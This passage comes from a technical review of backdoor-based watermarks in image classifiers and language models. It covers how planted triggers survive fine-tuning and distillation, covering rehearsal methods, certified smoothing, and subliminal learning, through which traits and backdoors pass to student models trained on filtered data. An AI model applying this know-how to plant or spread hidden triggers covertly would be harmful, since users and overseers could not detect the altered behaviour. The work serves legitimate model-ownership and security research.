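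Even where restoration works, the owner needs a way to train the suspect model, and query access alone is not enough. Ngo and colleagues suggest that the hosting service might let customers fine-tune the model, or that an impartial third party could retrain it.

### What the landscape pictures leave open

Ngo and colleagues illustrate the basin account with maps of the trigger loss over two-dimensional slices of the weight space. Contour lines show the loss, and a path shows how the network moves during training. In nearly all of the fine-tuning maps, the path turns sharply when retraining begins, and in most it then heads towards lower trigger loss. The students' paths turn less sharply.

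A slice through millions of dimensions depends on the directions that the researcher chooses, as *What can linear interpolation of neural network loss landscapes tell us?* (2021) points out. Ngo and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the weights moved most. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, applied it to a long random walk in many dimensions, where every step is pure chance. They proved that direction number $k$ accounts for a share of the movement equal to

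$$\rho_k=\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}$$

The first two directions account for about 61 and 15 per cent of the random walk's movement, and the walk appears on the map as a smooth curve. A smooth path is therefore not evidence that a basin guided the movement, even when the path captures most of it.

Ngo and colleagues also acknowledge that the loss shown on the map matches the network's real trigger loss at the end of retraining but not at many earlier points, so the map is least reliable for the fine-tuning stage. The turn in the path is ambiguous because changing the training data changes the direction of the steps, which could bend an unmarked network's path too.

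A stronger test would measure task loss and trigger loss along straight lines between the owner's model, the fine-tuned copy and the restored copy. Curved paths would not work, because Lubana and colleagues easily found curved low-loss paths between networks that relied on different cues. A loss barrier between the owner's model and a student would not prove much either, since two networks can behave alike even when their neurons are ordered differently.

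### Conditions that preserve or destroy a mark

The learning rate largely determines how far fine-tuning moves the weights. *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (Bansal, Chiang and colleagues, 2022) found that in the first pass of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the weights moved a distance of 2.85 at a learning rate of 0.0001 and 19.93 at 0.001. Later passes moved them less. The ordinary mark used for comparison disappeared in fewer than ten passes.

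The length of a test is therefore a poor guide to its severity. *ComMark* (2025) fine-tunes for 100 passes but changes only the network's last layer, leaving the earlier layers as the owner trained them. Gan and colleagues note that many marks claimed to be durable had been tested only at small learning rates. They used an initial rate of 0.05, but with a different training algorithm from Ngo and colleagues, so the two studies' rates are not directly comparable.

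The best type of trigger is harder to identify. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026) marked image encoders, networks that turn pictures into lists of features, and fine-tuned them on other collections of images. One mark survived very well and another poorly. The paper suggests the durable one lasted because its features were less entangled with the original data. If so, marks may survive fine-tuning better when they are less entangled, even though entanglement helps them reach a student model. Yet in Gan and colleagues' results for ordinary marks, shown in the table below, stamped text did best on CIFAR-10 and unrelated pictures did best on ImageNet.

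Giving all the triggers the same label also helps, most clearly in the vision transformers of Ngo and colleagues, who suggest that several labels take up more of the network's capacity and leave fewer examples of each. But using one label makes the ownership test harder to justify.

An authorised user can also mix some of the owner's clean data into the fine-tuning. Ngo and colleagues added a batch of original images after every two batches of new ones. This slowed the loss of noised and unrelated triggers in the residual network, and it helped entangled marks most. It did not help in the vision transformer, where some marks were lost faster.

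Watermarks in language models have survived fine-tuning well in at least one recent test. *R-CoT* (2026) describes a watermark that a trigger word activates in a model's written reasoning. After one round of fine-tuning on different portions of a mathematics dataset, detection never fell below 95.73 per cent in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and stayed above 98 per cent in a Qwen model. One round on mathematics is a limited test, and longer or more varied fine-tuning could lower these figures.

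### Training against the worst nearby change

Because unmarked models lie so close to the marked one, Gan and colleagues train the owner's model so that its neighbours carry the mark too. Their method resembles the margin-based method described earlier, except that it changes the weights instead of the trigger images. With $L_D$ for the loss on task data and $L_T$ for the loss on triggers, the objective is

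$$\min_{\theta}\Big[L_D(\theta)+\alpha\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_2}L_T(\theta+\delta)\Big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the permitted weight change that harms the triggers most. An exact search would be impractical, so each training step moves once in the direction that raises the trigger loss fastest:

$$\delta=\epsilon\,\lVert\theta\rVert_2\,\frac{\nabla L_T(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla L_T(\theta)\rVert_2}$$

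On CIFAR-10 the limit $\epsilon$ was 0.02, so the change to the weights was 2 per cent of the length of the weight vector. Training computes the weight update at the altered weights and applies it to the original ones.

This did not work at first. With stamped text, the survival rate after fine-tuning was 24.20 per cent, compared with 56.78 per cent for an ordinary mark. The cause appears to have been batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's signals using the average and spread of the current batch. A batch of only triggers has different statistics from the ordinary images on which the copier fine-tunes. When Gan and colleagues rescaled the trigger signals with the statistics of ordinary images, survival rose to 96.63 per cent.

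The table shows the percentage of triggered test images that still received the chosen label after fine-tuning. The ImageNet experiments used 100 classes.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10, ordinary mark | CIFAR-10, smoothing | CIFAR-10, Gan and colleagues | ImageNet, ordinary mark | ImageNet, Gan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stamped text | 56.78 | 26.98 | 96.63 | 22.18 | 57.56 |
| Added noise | 28.38 | 0.13 | 66.54 | 9.54 | 33.80 |
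| House numbers | 18.82 | 9.51 | 96.15 | 47.40 | 93.98 |

The improvement is large for every trigger, but a copier does not have to stay within the distance the owner trained for. Gan and colleagues acknowledge that what really constrains a copier is the need to keep the model accurate, and that they limit distance instead because accuracy is too hard to analyse. In tests by Ngo and colleagues, Gan and colleagues' method kept a good mark in the vision transformer at the lowest learning rate, but it was not the best method overall.

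*Safe and Robust Watermark Injection with a Single OoD Image* (2023) uses the same idea, applying harmful weight changes while adding a mark to a finished model. *CLMTracing* (2025) does something similar for language models that write code, and finds that it helps the mark survive fine-tuning. In its weakest configuration, half of the mark still survived.

### What a certificate covers

Bansal and colleagues wanted a guarantee that the watermark would survive, rather than just evidence that it had survived past attacks. While embedding the watermark, they add random noise to the weights and train the noisy network on the triggers, increasing the noise in stages. To check a suspect model, the owner adds noise to many copies of its weights, measures each copy's accuracy on the triggers, and takes the median.

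Let $h_p(\theta)$ be the accuracy below which a share $p$ of the noisy copies fall, so that $h_{0.5}$ is the median. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the copier changes the weights by $\delta$, Bansal and colleagues prove that

$$h_{\Phi(-\epsilon/\sigma)}(\theta)\;\le\;h_{0.5}(\theta+\delta)\qquad\text{whenever }\lVert\delta\rVert_2<\epsilon$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma=1$ and $\epsilon=1$, $\Phi(-1)$ is about 0.16. If 84 per cent of the noisy versions of the owner's model match on at least 51 per cent of the triggers, then the median match rate among noisy versions of any copy within a distance of 1 must also be at least 51 per cent. The bound holds because the distributions of noisy models around the two sets of weights largely overlap when the shift between them is small.

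When the triggers were CIFAR-10 images stamped with text, the method guaranteed 100 per cent trigger accuracy for weight changes up to a distance of 0.6, 51 per cent at 1 and 5 per cent at 1.2. The guarantee holds for any change to the weights within those distances. But it applies only to the median trigger accuracy over noisy copies of the model, so the owner needs access to the suspect's weights and cannot rely on it when counting answers from an ordinary interface.

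The guaranteed distance is also short. At a learning rate of 0.0001, fine-tuning moved the weights further than a distance of 1 within about a third to a half of the first pass. The owner cannot usefully extend the guarantee much further, because Bansal and colleagues found that the most harmful change of length 1.8 reduced a model's accuracy to 8.4 per cent. Fine-tuning at the higher rate moved the weights more than ten times that far in one pass, evidently in much less harmful directions. Distance is therefore a poor way to tell useful copies from ruined ones. *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Watermarking to Fine-tuning* (2025) stated that there was still no known watermark with a theoretical guarantee against fine-tuning itself.

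In practice, trigger accuracy stayed high in the noisy test well beyond the range of its guarantee, but not in the black-box test. After 50 passes of fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.001, the median trigger accuracy on CIFAR-10 with noise was still 100 per cent. Without noise, the same method scored 10.94 per cent, slightly below the 14.06 per cent for an ordinary mark. The mark may have survived in noisy versions of the copy but not in the copy itself. However, the stamped triggers all had the same label, so a network would also score 100 per cent if the noise made it give that label to every input. Testing unmarked models under the same noise would show whether this had happened.

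The certificate does not cover a newly trained student, whose weights are not the owner's plus a small change. Bansal and colleagues' "distillation" test was a form of fine-tuning, because the copier started from the owner's weights and used the owner's model only to label new data. They report that 100 per cent of triggers still worked on CIFAR-10 after this training on soft labels. They acknowledge that their method does not resist distillation from a random start, and Kim and colleagues' tests of smoothing confirmed this.

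## Can a trigger be inherited when no query contains it?

Suppose an owner marks a classifier with photographs of house numbers, and a copier extracts it by training a student on its answers to pictures of animals and vehicles only. The three explanations differ on whether the student can give the owner's answers on house numbers.

The coverage argument predicts that the student will match the trigger labels only at chance, unless the owner's model's answers on animals and vehicles carry usable traces of those labels. Lv and colleagues also use this argument to explain why most earlier marks fail. If marks are lost because they are stored separately from the task, the student can inherit this one, provided the owner's model recognises house numbers by features it also uses for the task. If marks are lost because triggers are isolated exceptions, the outcome depends on what the surrounding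 answers imply. Few ordinary answers contradict the label on a house number, so that label should survive better than the label "truck" on a cat.

One useful test is to change only how the owner trains the marked model, keeping the triggers and the queries fixed. If more of the watermark then survives in the student, the increase must come from the marked model's answers to ordinary queries.

### Rehearsing the theft

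In rehearsal, the owner simulates an extraction while embedding the mark. The owner trains a student on the marked model's answers, checks how the student responds to the triggers, and makes adjustments until the student gives the chosen answers.

Tan, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Network Watermarking against Model Extraction Attack*, present SSW, a method that adjusts the trigger images using two shadow models, which stand in for models the owner might later have to test. The positive shadow is trained on the marked model's answers, like a stolen copy, and the negative shadow is trained on true labels, like an independently trained model. The owner alters the trigger images so that the marked model and the positive shadow give the chosen label while the negative shadow gives a different one. The owner then retrains the marked model on the new triggers, updates the positive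 shadow and repeats the process. Without the negative shadow, the triggers could become images that any model would give the chosen label.

In *T2S*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues keep the triggers fixed and adjust the owner's model instead. They begin with a model that already carries an ordinary mark and a simulated student that has learned only the task. Let $\theta$ be the owner's weights and $\phi$ the student's. The student takes one step of imitation on a batch of ordinary training images, with step size $\lambda$:

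$$\phi'=\phi-\lambda\,\nabla_\phi L_{\text{soft}}(\phi,\theta)$$

The batch contains no triggers. The owner now measures the student's loss on the triggers, $L_T(\phi')$. This depends on $\theta$, because the owner's answers determined the student's step, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dL_T(\phi')}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial L_T}{\partial\phi'}\cdot\frac{\partial\phi'}{\partial\theta}=-\lambda\;\nabla L_T(\phi')^{\top}\,\frac{\partial^2 L_{\text{soft}}}{\partial\phi\,\partial\theta}$$

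The second derivative measures how a change in the owner's weights would change the direction of the student's step. The owner then updates

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\mu\left(\frac{dL_T(\phi')}{d\theta}+\alpha\,\nabla_\theta L_D(\theta)\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the owner's step size, $L_D$ is the loss on the real task and $\alpha$ controls how strongly the owner protects accuracy. For small steps, the first term turns the student's imitation step towards the direction that would teach it the triggers.

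In a linear model trained with squared error, if the owner's score on a query $x$ exceeds the student's by $d$, one step adds $\lambda d\,x$ to the student's weights and raises its score on a trigger $x_T$ by $\lambda d\,(x\cdot x_T)$. With $\lambda=0.1$, $x=(1,2,0)$ and $x_T=(0,1,1)$, an owner that raises its own score on the query by 0.5 raises the student's trigger score by 0.1. If the trigger is $(0,0,1)$, the product $x\cdot x_T$ is zero, so the owner's answer on that query has no effect on the student's trigger score. Rehearsal therefore requires triggers and queries to share some of the features the student uses, although the images need not look alike.

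### What rehearsal achieved

Mei and colleagues compared T2S with SSW, entangled watermarking and ordinary stamped text. The copier made 50,000 queries using the owner's training images, and the student model had the same design as the owner's. The table gives survival rates in per cent. The last column is for a different attack, which used 20 million computer-generated queries.

| Method | CIFAR-10, soft | CIFAR-10, hard | CIFAR-100, soft | CIFAR-100, hard | CIFAR-10, generated queries |
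|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stamped text | 1.20 | 0.00 | 34.69 | 0.00 | 84.80 |
| Entangled | 15.00 | 0.60 | 50.76 | 3.62 | 87.40 |
| SSW, fine-tuned | 65.25 | 21.60 | 91.24 | 15.41 | 100.00 |
| SSW, from scratch | 89.60 | 72.40 | 92.73 | 34.75 | 100.00 |
| T2S | 99.87 | 97.56 | 95.42 | 68.68 | 100.00 |

Unmarked CIFAR-10 models gave the chosen answer on only 0.32 per cent of the T2S triggers, so the students' matches did not come from the images alone. The mark also passed to a second generation, with 99.93 per cent of the triggers still working in a new student extracted from a soft-label student.

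The main T2S triggers were task images stamped with a calculated pattern. On CIFAR-10 the pattern strengthened the features of trucks, and the owner labelled the stamped images "frog". Mei and colleagues also tested unrelated pictures and mixtures of two classes, each with and without rehearsal. All figures are for soft labels.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10, no rehearsal | CIFAR-10, rehearsal | CIFAR-100, no rehearsal | CIFAR-100, rehearsal |
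|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated pictures | 52.33 | 94.47 | 52.67 | 94.60 |
| Two-class mixtures | 31.30 | 99.73 | 21.53 | 94.67 |
| Stamped task images | 3.73 | 99.87 | 28.87 | 97.40 |

The most direct evidence is in the first row, where rehearsal raised survival by about 42 percentage points on both tasks, although the out-of-distribution triggers and the source of the queries stayed the same. The answers to ordinary images can evidently carry far more of a watermark than the coverage argument assumes, and an owner can deliberately strengthen the watermark's traces in those answers.

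The 52 per cent without rehearsal is harder to interpret. The unrelated pictures all shared one label, and an unmarked classifier, which has to put every picture in some class, may often have given them that label too. Mei and colleagues report the match rate of unmarked models only for the stamped triggers, so their results don't rule this out.

On CIFAR-10, rehearsal reversed the ranking of the triggers, moving the stamped images from worst to best. The isolated-exception argument predicts their poor result without rehearsal, since they have strong truck features but the label "frog". They may do best with rehearsal because features shared with the task give the owner more influence over the student's response. Mei and colleagues themselves attribute the usual loss to separate storage and suggest that rehearsal reshapes the model's internal representation of the mark. Survival rates alone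 cannot confirm this, since rehearsal might change the answers without bringing the features together.

### Soft, hard and true labels

Survival fell for every method in the CIFAR tests when hard labels replaced soft ones, and most of the marks that had survived well with soft labels on CIFAR-100 lost more than half of their triggers. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the rehearsed marks barely changed. T2S fell from 93.93 to 90.40 per cent, and the fine-tuned version of SSW rose slightly.

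The T2S result with hard labels on CIFAR-10 also indicates how the student inherited the mark. The copier used the owner's own training images. If the owner's model had classified them all correctly, the hard labels would have matched the true labels, and the student would in effect have been an unmarked model. Since the student matched on 97.56 per cent of the triggers, the owner's model must have misclassified some ordinary images, or altered versions of them, and those errors must have passed the mark to the student.

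True labels should then weaken a mark by correcting the errors. Kim and colleagues tested this with the same network design for the owner's model and the student:

| Mark | Task | Soft labels | Hard labels | Soft and true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin-based | CIFAR-10 | 82.00 | 51.33 | 72.67 |
| Margin-based | CIFAR-100 | 70.67 | 40.00 | 62.66 |
| Entangled | CIFAR-10 | 51.01 | 36.05 | 1.64 |
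| Entangled | CIFAR-100 | 30.90 | 15.10 | 5.73 |

True labels reduced the margin-based mark by 8 to 9 percentage points but almost removed the entangled one. The entangled mark survived better with hard labels than with a combination of soft and true labels, which suggests that it was passed on mainly through wrong top-class answers. The margin-based mark survived better with the combination, so the owner's exact probabilities probably mattered more for it.

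Mei and colleagues also combined soft and true labels, and the share of T2S triggers that survived fell from 99.87 to 73.87 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 95.42 to 80.67 per cent on CIFAR-100. They attribute the drop to the true labels. But they had also replaced the student's 18-layer residual network with MobileNet-v2, a compact design for phones, which may explain part of it. The lower CIFAR-10 result also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 19 points.

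### Queries from elsewhere

A copier without the owner's data has to use other images. In the T2S tests, this made little difference to the mark's survival, even though the student learns the task less directly from such images. With a CIFAR-10 model, survival was 99.76 per cent when the queries came from CIFAR-100 and 100 per cent with either of two other photograph collections. With a CIFAR-100 model, it ranged from 94.48 per cent with CIFAR-10 queries to 98.52 per cent with Tiny-ImageNet queries, compared with 95.42 per cent with the owner's images.

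The effect was larger in one of Kim and colleagues' experiments. They watermarked a CIFAR-10 model with the margin-based method, using blends of two photographs as triggers. A student trained on CIFAR-10 queries kept 67 per cent of the triggers, and one trained on CIFAR-100 queries kept 89 per cent. With CIFAR-10 images and their true labels added, the figure was 42 per cent. But queries from another dataset do not always help. In their main experiment, a student trained on house-number queries kept somewhat fewer triggers than one trained on the owner's images, and the house-number student was only 64 per cent accurate on the task.

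Mei and colleagues suggest that the owner's training makes the correct answers compete with the mark. On familiar images, training pushes the model towards the correct answers, which may hide some of the mark's influence. Training doesn't do this for images from another collection, so the model's answers to those may reveal more of the mark. A simpler explanation, based on the coverage argument, is that images from another collection reach parts of the input space that task images miss, including some nearer the triggers.

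A copier who has no images can train a second network, a generator, alongside the student to produce the queries. The generator is usually trained to find inputs on which the student and the owner's model disagree. The most surprising result was that even stamped text, which ordinary extraction almost erased, survived this attack at 84.80 per cent on CIFAR-10.

That aim helps explain why simple marks survive. A copy that lacks the mark disagrees with the original on stamped images, so the generator can be rewarded for producing patterns that resemble the stamp, even though the copier knows nothing about it. Generated images also need not look like photographs, and the copier sent 400 times as many queries as in the other attack. The mark would then survive because of better query coverage, like the natural pattern that Lee and colleagues found in ordinary photographs. Kim and colleagues'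 success with queries altered to trace the decision boundary supports the same reading.

The comparison changes the number of queries, their appearance and the way the copier chooses them, so it does not show which matters most. Sending 20 million ordinary photographs, or only 50,000 generated images, would help separate these factors. A student does not seem to need to copy the task well to inherit the triggers. On Tiny-ImageNet, the student trained with generated queries was about 12 per cent accurate, yet 65.11 per cent of the stamped-text triggers survived.

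### Students with a different architecture

Mei and colleagues rehearsed with a student of the same design as the owner's model, so testing students of other designs shows whether the watermark transfers only to the design used in rehearsal. A wider residual network inherited 99.96 per cent of the triggers from a CIFAR-10 residual network, a mobile vision transformer inherited 85.20 per cent, and a small standard vision transformer inherited 80.53 per cent. The small standard transformer was only 70.81 per cent accurate on the task. Mei and colleagues attribute the lower figures to the transformers' need for more data.

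A student sometimes kept more of the triggers when its design differed from that of the owner's model. When the owner's model was the mobile vision transformer, on Tiny-ImageNet, a residual network kept 96.60 per cent of the triggers and a student of the same design kept 93.93 per cent. By contrast, Kim and colleagues' margin-based mark lost most of its triggers in a VGG11 student. Rehearsed marks seem to depend less on the student's design, although the two studies used different triggers and student networks.

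### Which triggers pass without rehearsal

The extraction experiments in *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* compare four kinds of trigger under five embedding methods. The students had the same architecture as the owner's model and trained on hard labels for the owner's CIFAR-10 training images. Every trigger was labelled "airplane". The table shows survival in per cent.

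| Network and trigger | Joint training | ROWBACK | Smoothing | Entangled | Gan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual, added noise | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 65.50 | 0.00 |
| Residual, stamped text | 1.50 | 6.50 | 4.50 | 8.50 | 3.50 |
| Residual, house numbers | 18.00 | 42.00 | 30.50 | 69.00 | 40.50 |
| Residual, adversarial | 19.50 | 26.00 | 14.00 | 65.00 | 12.50 |
| Transformer, added noise | 4.50 | – | 30.00 | – | 47.00 |
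| Transformer, stamped text | 4.00 | – | 3.00 | – | 7.50 |
| Transformer, house numbers | 27.50 | – | 87.50 | – | 96.50 |
| Transformer, adversarial | 26.50 | – | 38.50 | – | 73.50 |

House numbers had the highest survival rate in nearly every column, even though no query resembled them. This appears to be a problem for the coverage argument.

But Ngo and colleagues report only how accurately unmarked networks performed the task, not how often they classified the triggers as airplanes. If an unmarked network classified a fifth of house numbers as airplanes, the 18 per cent under joint training would not be evidence of inheritance. The query labels make this concern more serious because, to the extent that the owner's model classified its own training images correctly, the students trained on true labels and were close to unmarked networks themselves.

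The results for the noised triggers are easier to interpret. With four of the five methods, the residual students matched none of these triggers, so an unmarked residual network would probably match very few. The 65.50 per cent match rate for the entangled mark is therefore good evidence of inheritance. The entangled models were also less accurate, at about 82 per cent on test images against 87.86 per cent for an unmarked network, and their errors could have passed the mark to the students.

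Smoothing and Gan and colleagues' method guard only against small weight changes, so they should help little when a student has new weights. Yet in the transformer results, survival on house numbers rose from 27.50 per cent to 87.50 and 96.50 per cent. Either these methods also change the answers to ordinary queries, or transformers vary widely in how often they classify a house number as an airplane. Testing several unmarked transformers would distinguish between these explanations.

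### When the student starts as a copy

Some experiments described as distillation give the student much more than the teacher's answers. In *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) watermark models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. Their method, GuardVLA, hides a pattern in the training images. To verify the watermark, the owner replaces two parts of the suspect model with specially trained ones and reads a detection score. After distillation, the score was still 100 per cent, while the robot's success rate fell from 96.8 to 93.2 per cent.

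The student in this test started with all the weights of its teacher, the marked model. Sun and colleagues trained it for 400 steps using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. The student also received task supervision and the teacher's intermediate representations. Because the two models were identical at the start, the student initially had nothing to learn by imitating the teacher. The result is therefore evidence about light fine-tuning, and it provides little evidence on whether a newly trained student would inherit the mark.

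The owner and the copier may both start from the same public base model. The copier's student then starts without the mark but shares most of its internal structure with the marked model, so it falls between a copy of the marked model and a network with random weights.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described what they called subliminal learning. They gave a language model a trait, such as a liking for a particular animal, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything except the numbers and fine-tuned a second model on them. The second model often acquired the same trait, provided both models came from the same base model.

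Their experiment with handwritten digits is closer to watermarking. Kitkana and Arora repeated it 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026). The teacher and student started with identical random weights, and each had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs. The teacher learned to classify digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student then trained on images of random noise to match only the teacher's three spare outputs. Although the student never saw a digit or received an answer about one during training, it classified real digits with 55.28 per cent accuracy on average, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing.

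Cloud and colleagues supported their findings with a theorem about a single training step. Let both models start at weights $\theta_0$, and let the teacher take a small step $\varepsilon\Delta$, where $\Delta=-\nabla L(\theta_0)$ is the direction that lowers some loss $L$ fastest. Let $J_x$ be the matrix that describes how the outputs on input $x$ change with the weights. The teacher's outputs on $x$ then shift by about $\varepsilon J_x\Delta$. If the student takes one step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's on queries $Q$, its direction is proportional to

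$$\Delta_S=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{x\in Q}J_x^{\top}J_x\,\Delta$$

and therefore

$$\Delta\cdot\Delta_S=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{x\in Q}\lVert J_x\Delta\rVert^2\;\ge\;0$$

To a first approximation, a small step by the student therefore cannot raise the teacher's loss, whatever the queries are. If the teacher's change affects any of the answers, the student's step lowers that loss. The shared start is essential because it gives both models the same $J_x$, as *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) points out. With different starts, the two matrices differ and the student's step may raise the loss.

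The theorem does not guarantee that the student inherits the trigger. In the linear example from the coverage argument, suppose the owner's model and the student both start at $(0.1,\,0.2,\,-0.3)$, and the owner's training ends at $(2,-1,4)$. Training on queries whose third feature is zero still moves the student only to $(2,-1,-0.3)$. The dot product of the two movements is 5.05, which is positive as the theorem requires, but the student has learned only the task and still lacks the trigger.

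If the owner trains on task data and triggers together, $L$ is the combined loss on both. The student can lower it by improving on the task while doing no better, or even worse, on the triggers. The guarantee applies to the trigger loss by itself only if the owner's step trained on the triggers alone.

Real distillation also takes many steps. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the theorem as holding locally, near the shared start. A larger change in the teacher first makes the signal clearer, but nothing guarantees that later steps will continue in the same direction. Kitkana and Arora found that they mostly did in the digit experiment. The student's imitation step helped with digits on 78 per cent of steps, though the imitation direction and the direction that helped with digits were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. The skill came from this slight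 alignment, repeated over many steps. When they removed the helpful component at each step, accuracy fell to 10.14 per cent, while the student matched the spare outputs as well as before.

A base model that existed before the owner chose the triggers contains no information about their labels, so the student must still get that information from the watermarked model's answers. But sharing that base with the watermarked model can help the student turn traces in those answers into the same behaviour, even when no query contains a trigger.

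### How much a shared base model matters

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested the shared-start condition on small Pythia language models. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal and trained students on the teachers' filtered numbers. They trained control students on numbers from a model without the preference, then counted how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control.

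| Relation between teacher's and student's base models | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same random start, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different random start, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

Only the first row meets the theorem's condition, which requires the models to have the same weights when fine-tuning begins. Two models that share random weights before pretraining have different weights by the end of it. Some transfer occurred in every row, so a shared start is not strictly necessary, but it made transfer far stronger and more reliable.

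Part of the signal was simpler than the theorem suggests, because it lay in how often each number appeared. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. Training on these sequences still produced 40 to 92 per cent of the original transfer in the Pythia model family, but only 5 to 36 per cent in the OLMo family.

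Researchers disagree on whether the effect depends on low-rank training. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it was strongest when the low-rank correction was of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that it also disappeared under full fine-tuning in three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Tang and colleagues did obtain transfer with full fine-tuning, but in a model with 160 million weights. A large model may therefore inherit little if a copier retrains all its weights.

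In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, the result also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before each conversation. A student trained with its default system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of answers about favourite animals. Without that prompt, the figure was 12.9 per cent, close to the original model's 8.9 per cent. An owner testing a suspect service usually cannot control the system prompt, so an inherited mark might not appear.

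These findings suggest that a student built from the owner's base model is more likely to inherit a trigger than one that starts with random weights, as most students in the image experiments did. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) lists backdoors among the traits that earlier work has passed on this way. A trigger is still harder to pass on than a favourite animal, because a general preference can shift a model's probabilities on many ordinary inputs, while the owner wants a trigger to change almost nothing until someone uses it. The students that Sumit and colleagues trained without triggered prompts showed no sign of the trigger, but they were smaller than their teachers and so could not have started from the same weights. A direct test would distil one watermarked language model on trigger-free queries into two students of equal size, one built from the owner's base model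 and the other from a different base model.

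## Does a mark that survives cost accuracy or accuse innocent models?

A student model that never sees a trigger can inherit the mark only from the ordinary answers of the owner's model, so the owner has to alter some of those answers. If a change alters the top class, customers get a wrong answer. Hu and colleagues argue that an owner who reads the mark from a single predicted label cannot avoid these errors, because one label cannot encode both the right answer and an independent signal.

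### One label for two messages

Their argument uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another. Let $C$ be the number of classes, $\hat Y$ the model's predicted label, $Y_{\text{sem}}$ the class that the input really belongs to, and $Y_w$ the label the owner chose for the mark. If the owner chooses $Y_w$ independently of the true class, then

$$I(\hat Y;Y_w\mid Y_{\text{sem}})\;\le\;\log C-I(\hat Y;Y_{\text{sem}})$$

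The left side is the information the prediction gives about the owner's label to someone who already knows the true class. On the right, $\log C$ is the most information one of $C$ labels can carry, and $I(\hat Y;Y_{\text{sem}})$ is the part the task uses. The bound holds because, given the true class, the prediction can give no more information about the mark than its own remaining uncertainty, $H(\hat Y)-I(\hat Y;Y_{\text{sem}})$, and $H(\hat Y)$ cannot exceed $\log C$.

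With ten equally common classes, a label carries at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits. A model that is always right uses all of them, leaving none for the mark. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the other nine classes, uses 2.54 bits and leaves 0.79 bits for the mark.

These quantities are averages over a set of inputs, and the conclusion depends on which inputs are in the set. On the triggers alone, the owner does not want the right answer, so the whole label can carry the mark. Over all inputs, the triggers are rare. Suppose 100 of 50,000 inputs are triggers with random wrong labels and the model is right about the rest, so its accuracy is 99.8 per cent. The bound then allows about 0.027 bits per input, or 1,360 bits in total, while the hundred trigger labels need only 317 bits. The bound therefore does not show that planting a few rare triggers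 must noticeably reduce accuracy.

It matters more for the copier's queries, because an independent mark can pass through hard labels only if the owner's model misclassifies some of those queries. The bound limits how much information those mistakes can carry, but it does not determine how many a student needs.

### What surviving marks cost in experiments

Hu and colleagues compared several watermarks on CIFAR-10, training 20 models with each. They set each detection threshold to give a false positive on one unmarked model in twenty, then counted how many marked models they could still detect after an attack. The attacker had a fifth of the training data. All figures are percentages.

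| Mark | Owner's accuracy | Detected after fine-tuning | Detected after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6 | – | – |
| Unrelated pictures | 94.1 | 20 | 20 |
| Stamped logos | 94.2 | 5 | 10 |
| Entangled watermark | 91.5 | 60 | 80 |
| MEA-Defender | 76.9 | 100 | 100 |

The two marks that rarely survived lowered accuracy by half a percentage point or less. Entangling the triggers with ordinary images lowered it by 3.1 points, and MEA-Defender, which builds triggers from two ordinary classes, lowered it by 17.7. A large loss of accuracy did not guarantee survival. On CIFAR-100, MEA-Defender reduced accuracy from 75.6 to 59.9 per cent, and the test identified none of the distilled students.

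Hu and colleagues also fine-tuned the models from the 250-rotated-image experiment described in the section on isolated exceptions. An unmarked model was 93.83 per cent accurate and matched 9.20 per cent of the triggers.

| Trigger labels | Owner's accuracy | Triggers, owner's model | Triggers, fine-tuned copy | Triggers, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed wrong label | 82.52 | 95.47 | 10.13 | 46.53 |
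| Random labels | 91.55 | 92.27 | 16.13 | 13.07 |

The fixed label survived better than the random labels in the student, but it disappeared after fine-tuning. This is probably because fine-tuning on correctly labelled images repairs the class that the mark had damaged, whereas a student copies the damaged answers. The random labels lowered accuracy by 2.28 percentage points, although 250 images are only 0.5 per cent of CIFAR-10's training set. The triggers alone don't explain a loss that large, so training on them must also have changed the model's answers to other images.

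Other experiments found smaller losses of accuracy. *T2S* reports that the entangled mark reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy by 0.9 points and the rehearsed mark by 0.5, from 90.05 to 89.54 per cent. Yet the rehearsed mark survived almost completely in students trained on hard labels. In a large comparison of watermarks, Lukas and colleagues measured losses of about one point for nearly every scheme. *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) tested 11 schemes on five datasets and found that most marked models lost less than 4 per cent. Its entangled models, however, recognised too few triggers to support an ownership claim even before an attack.

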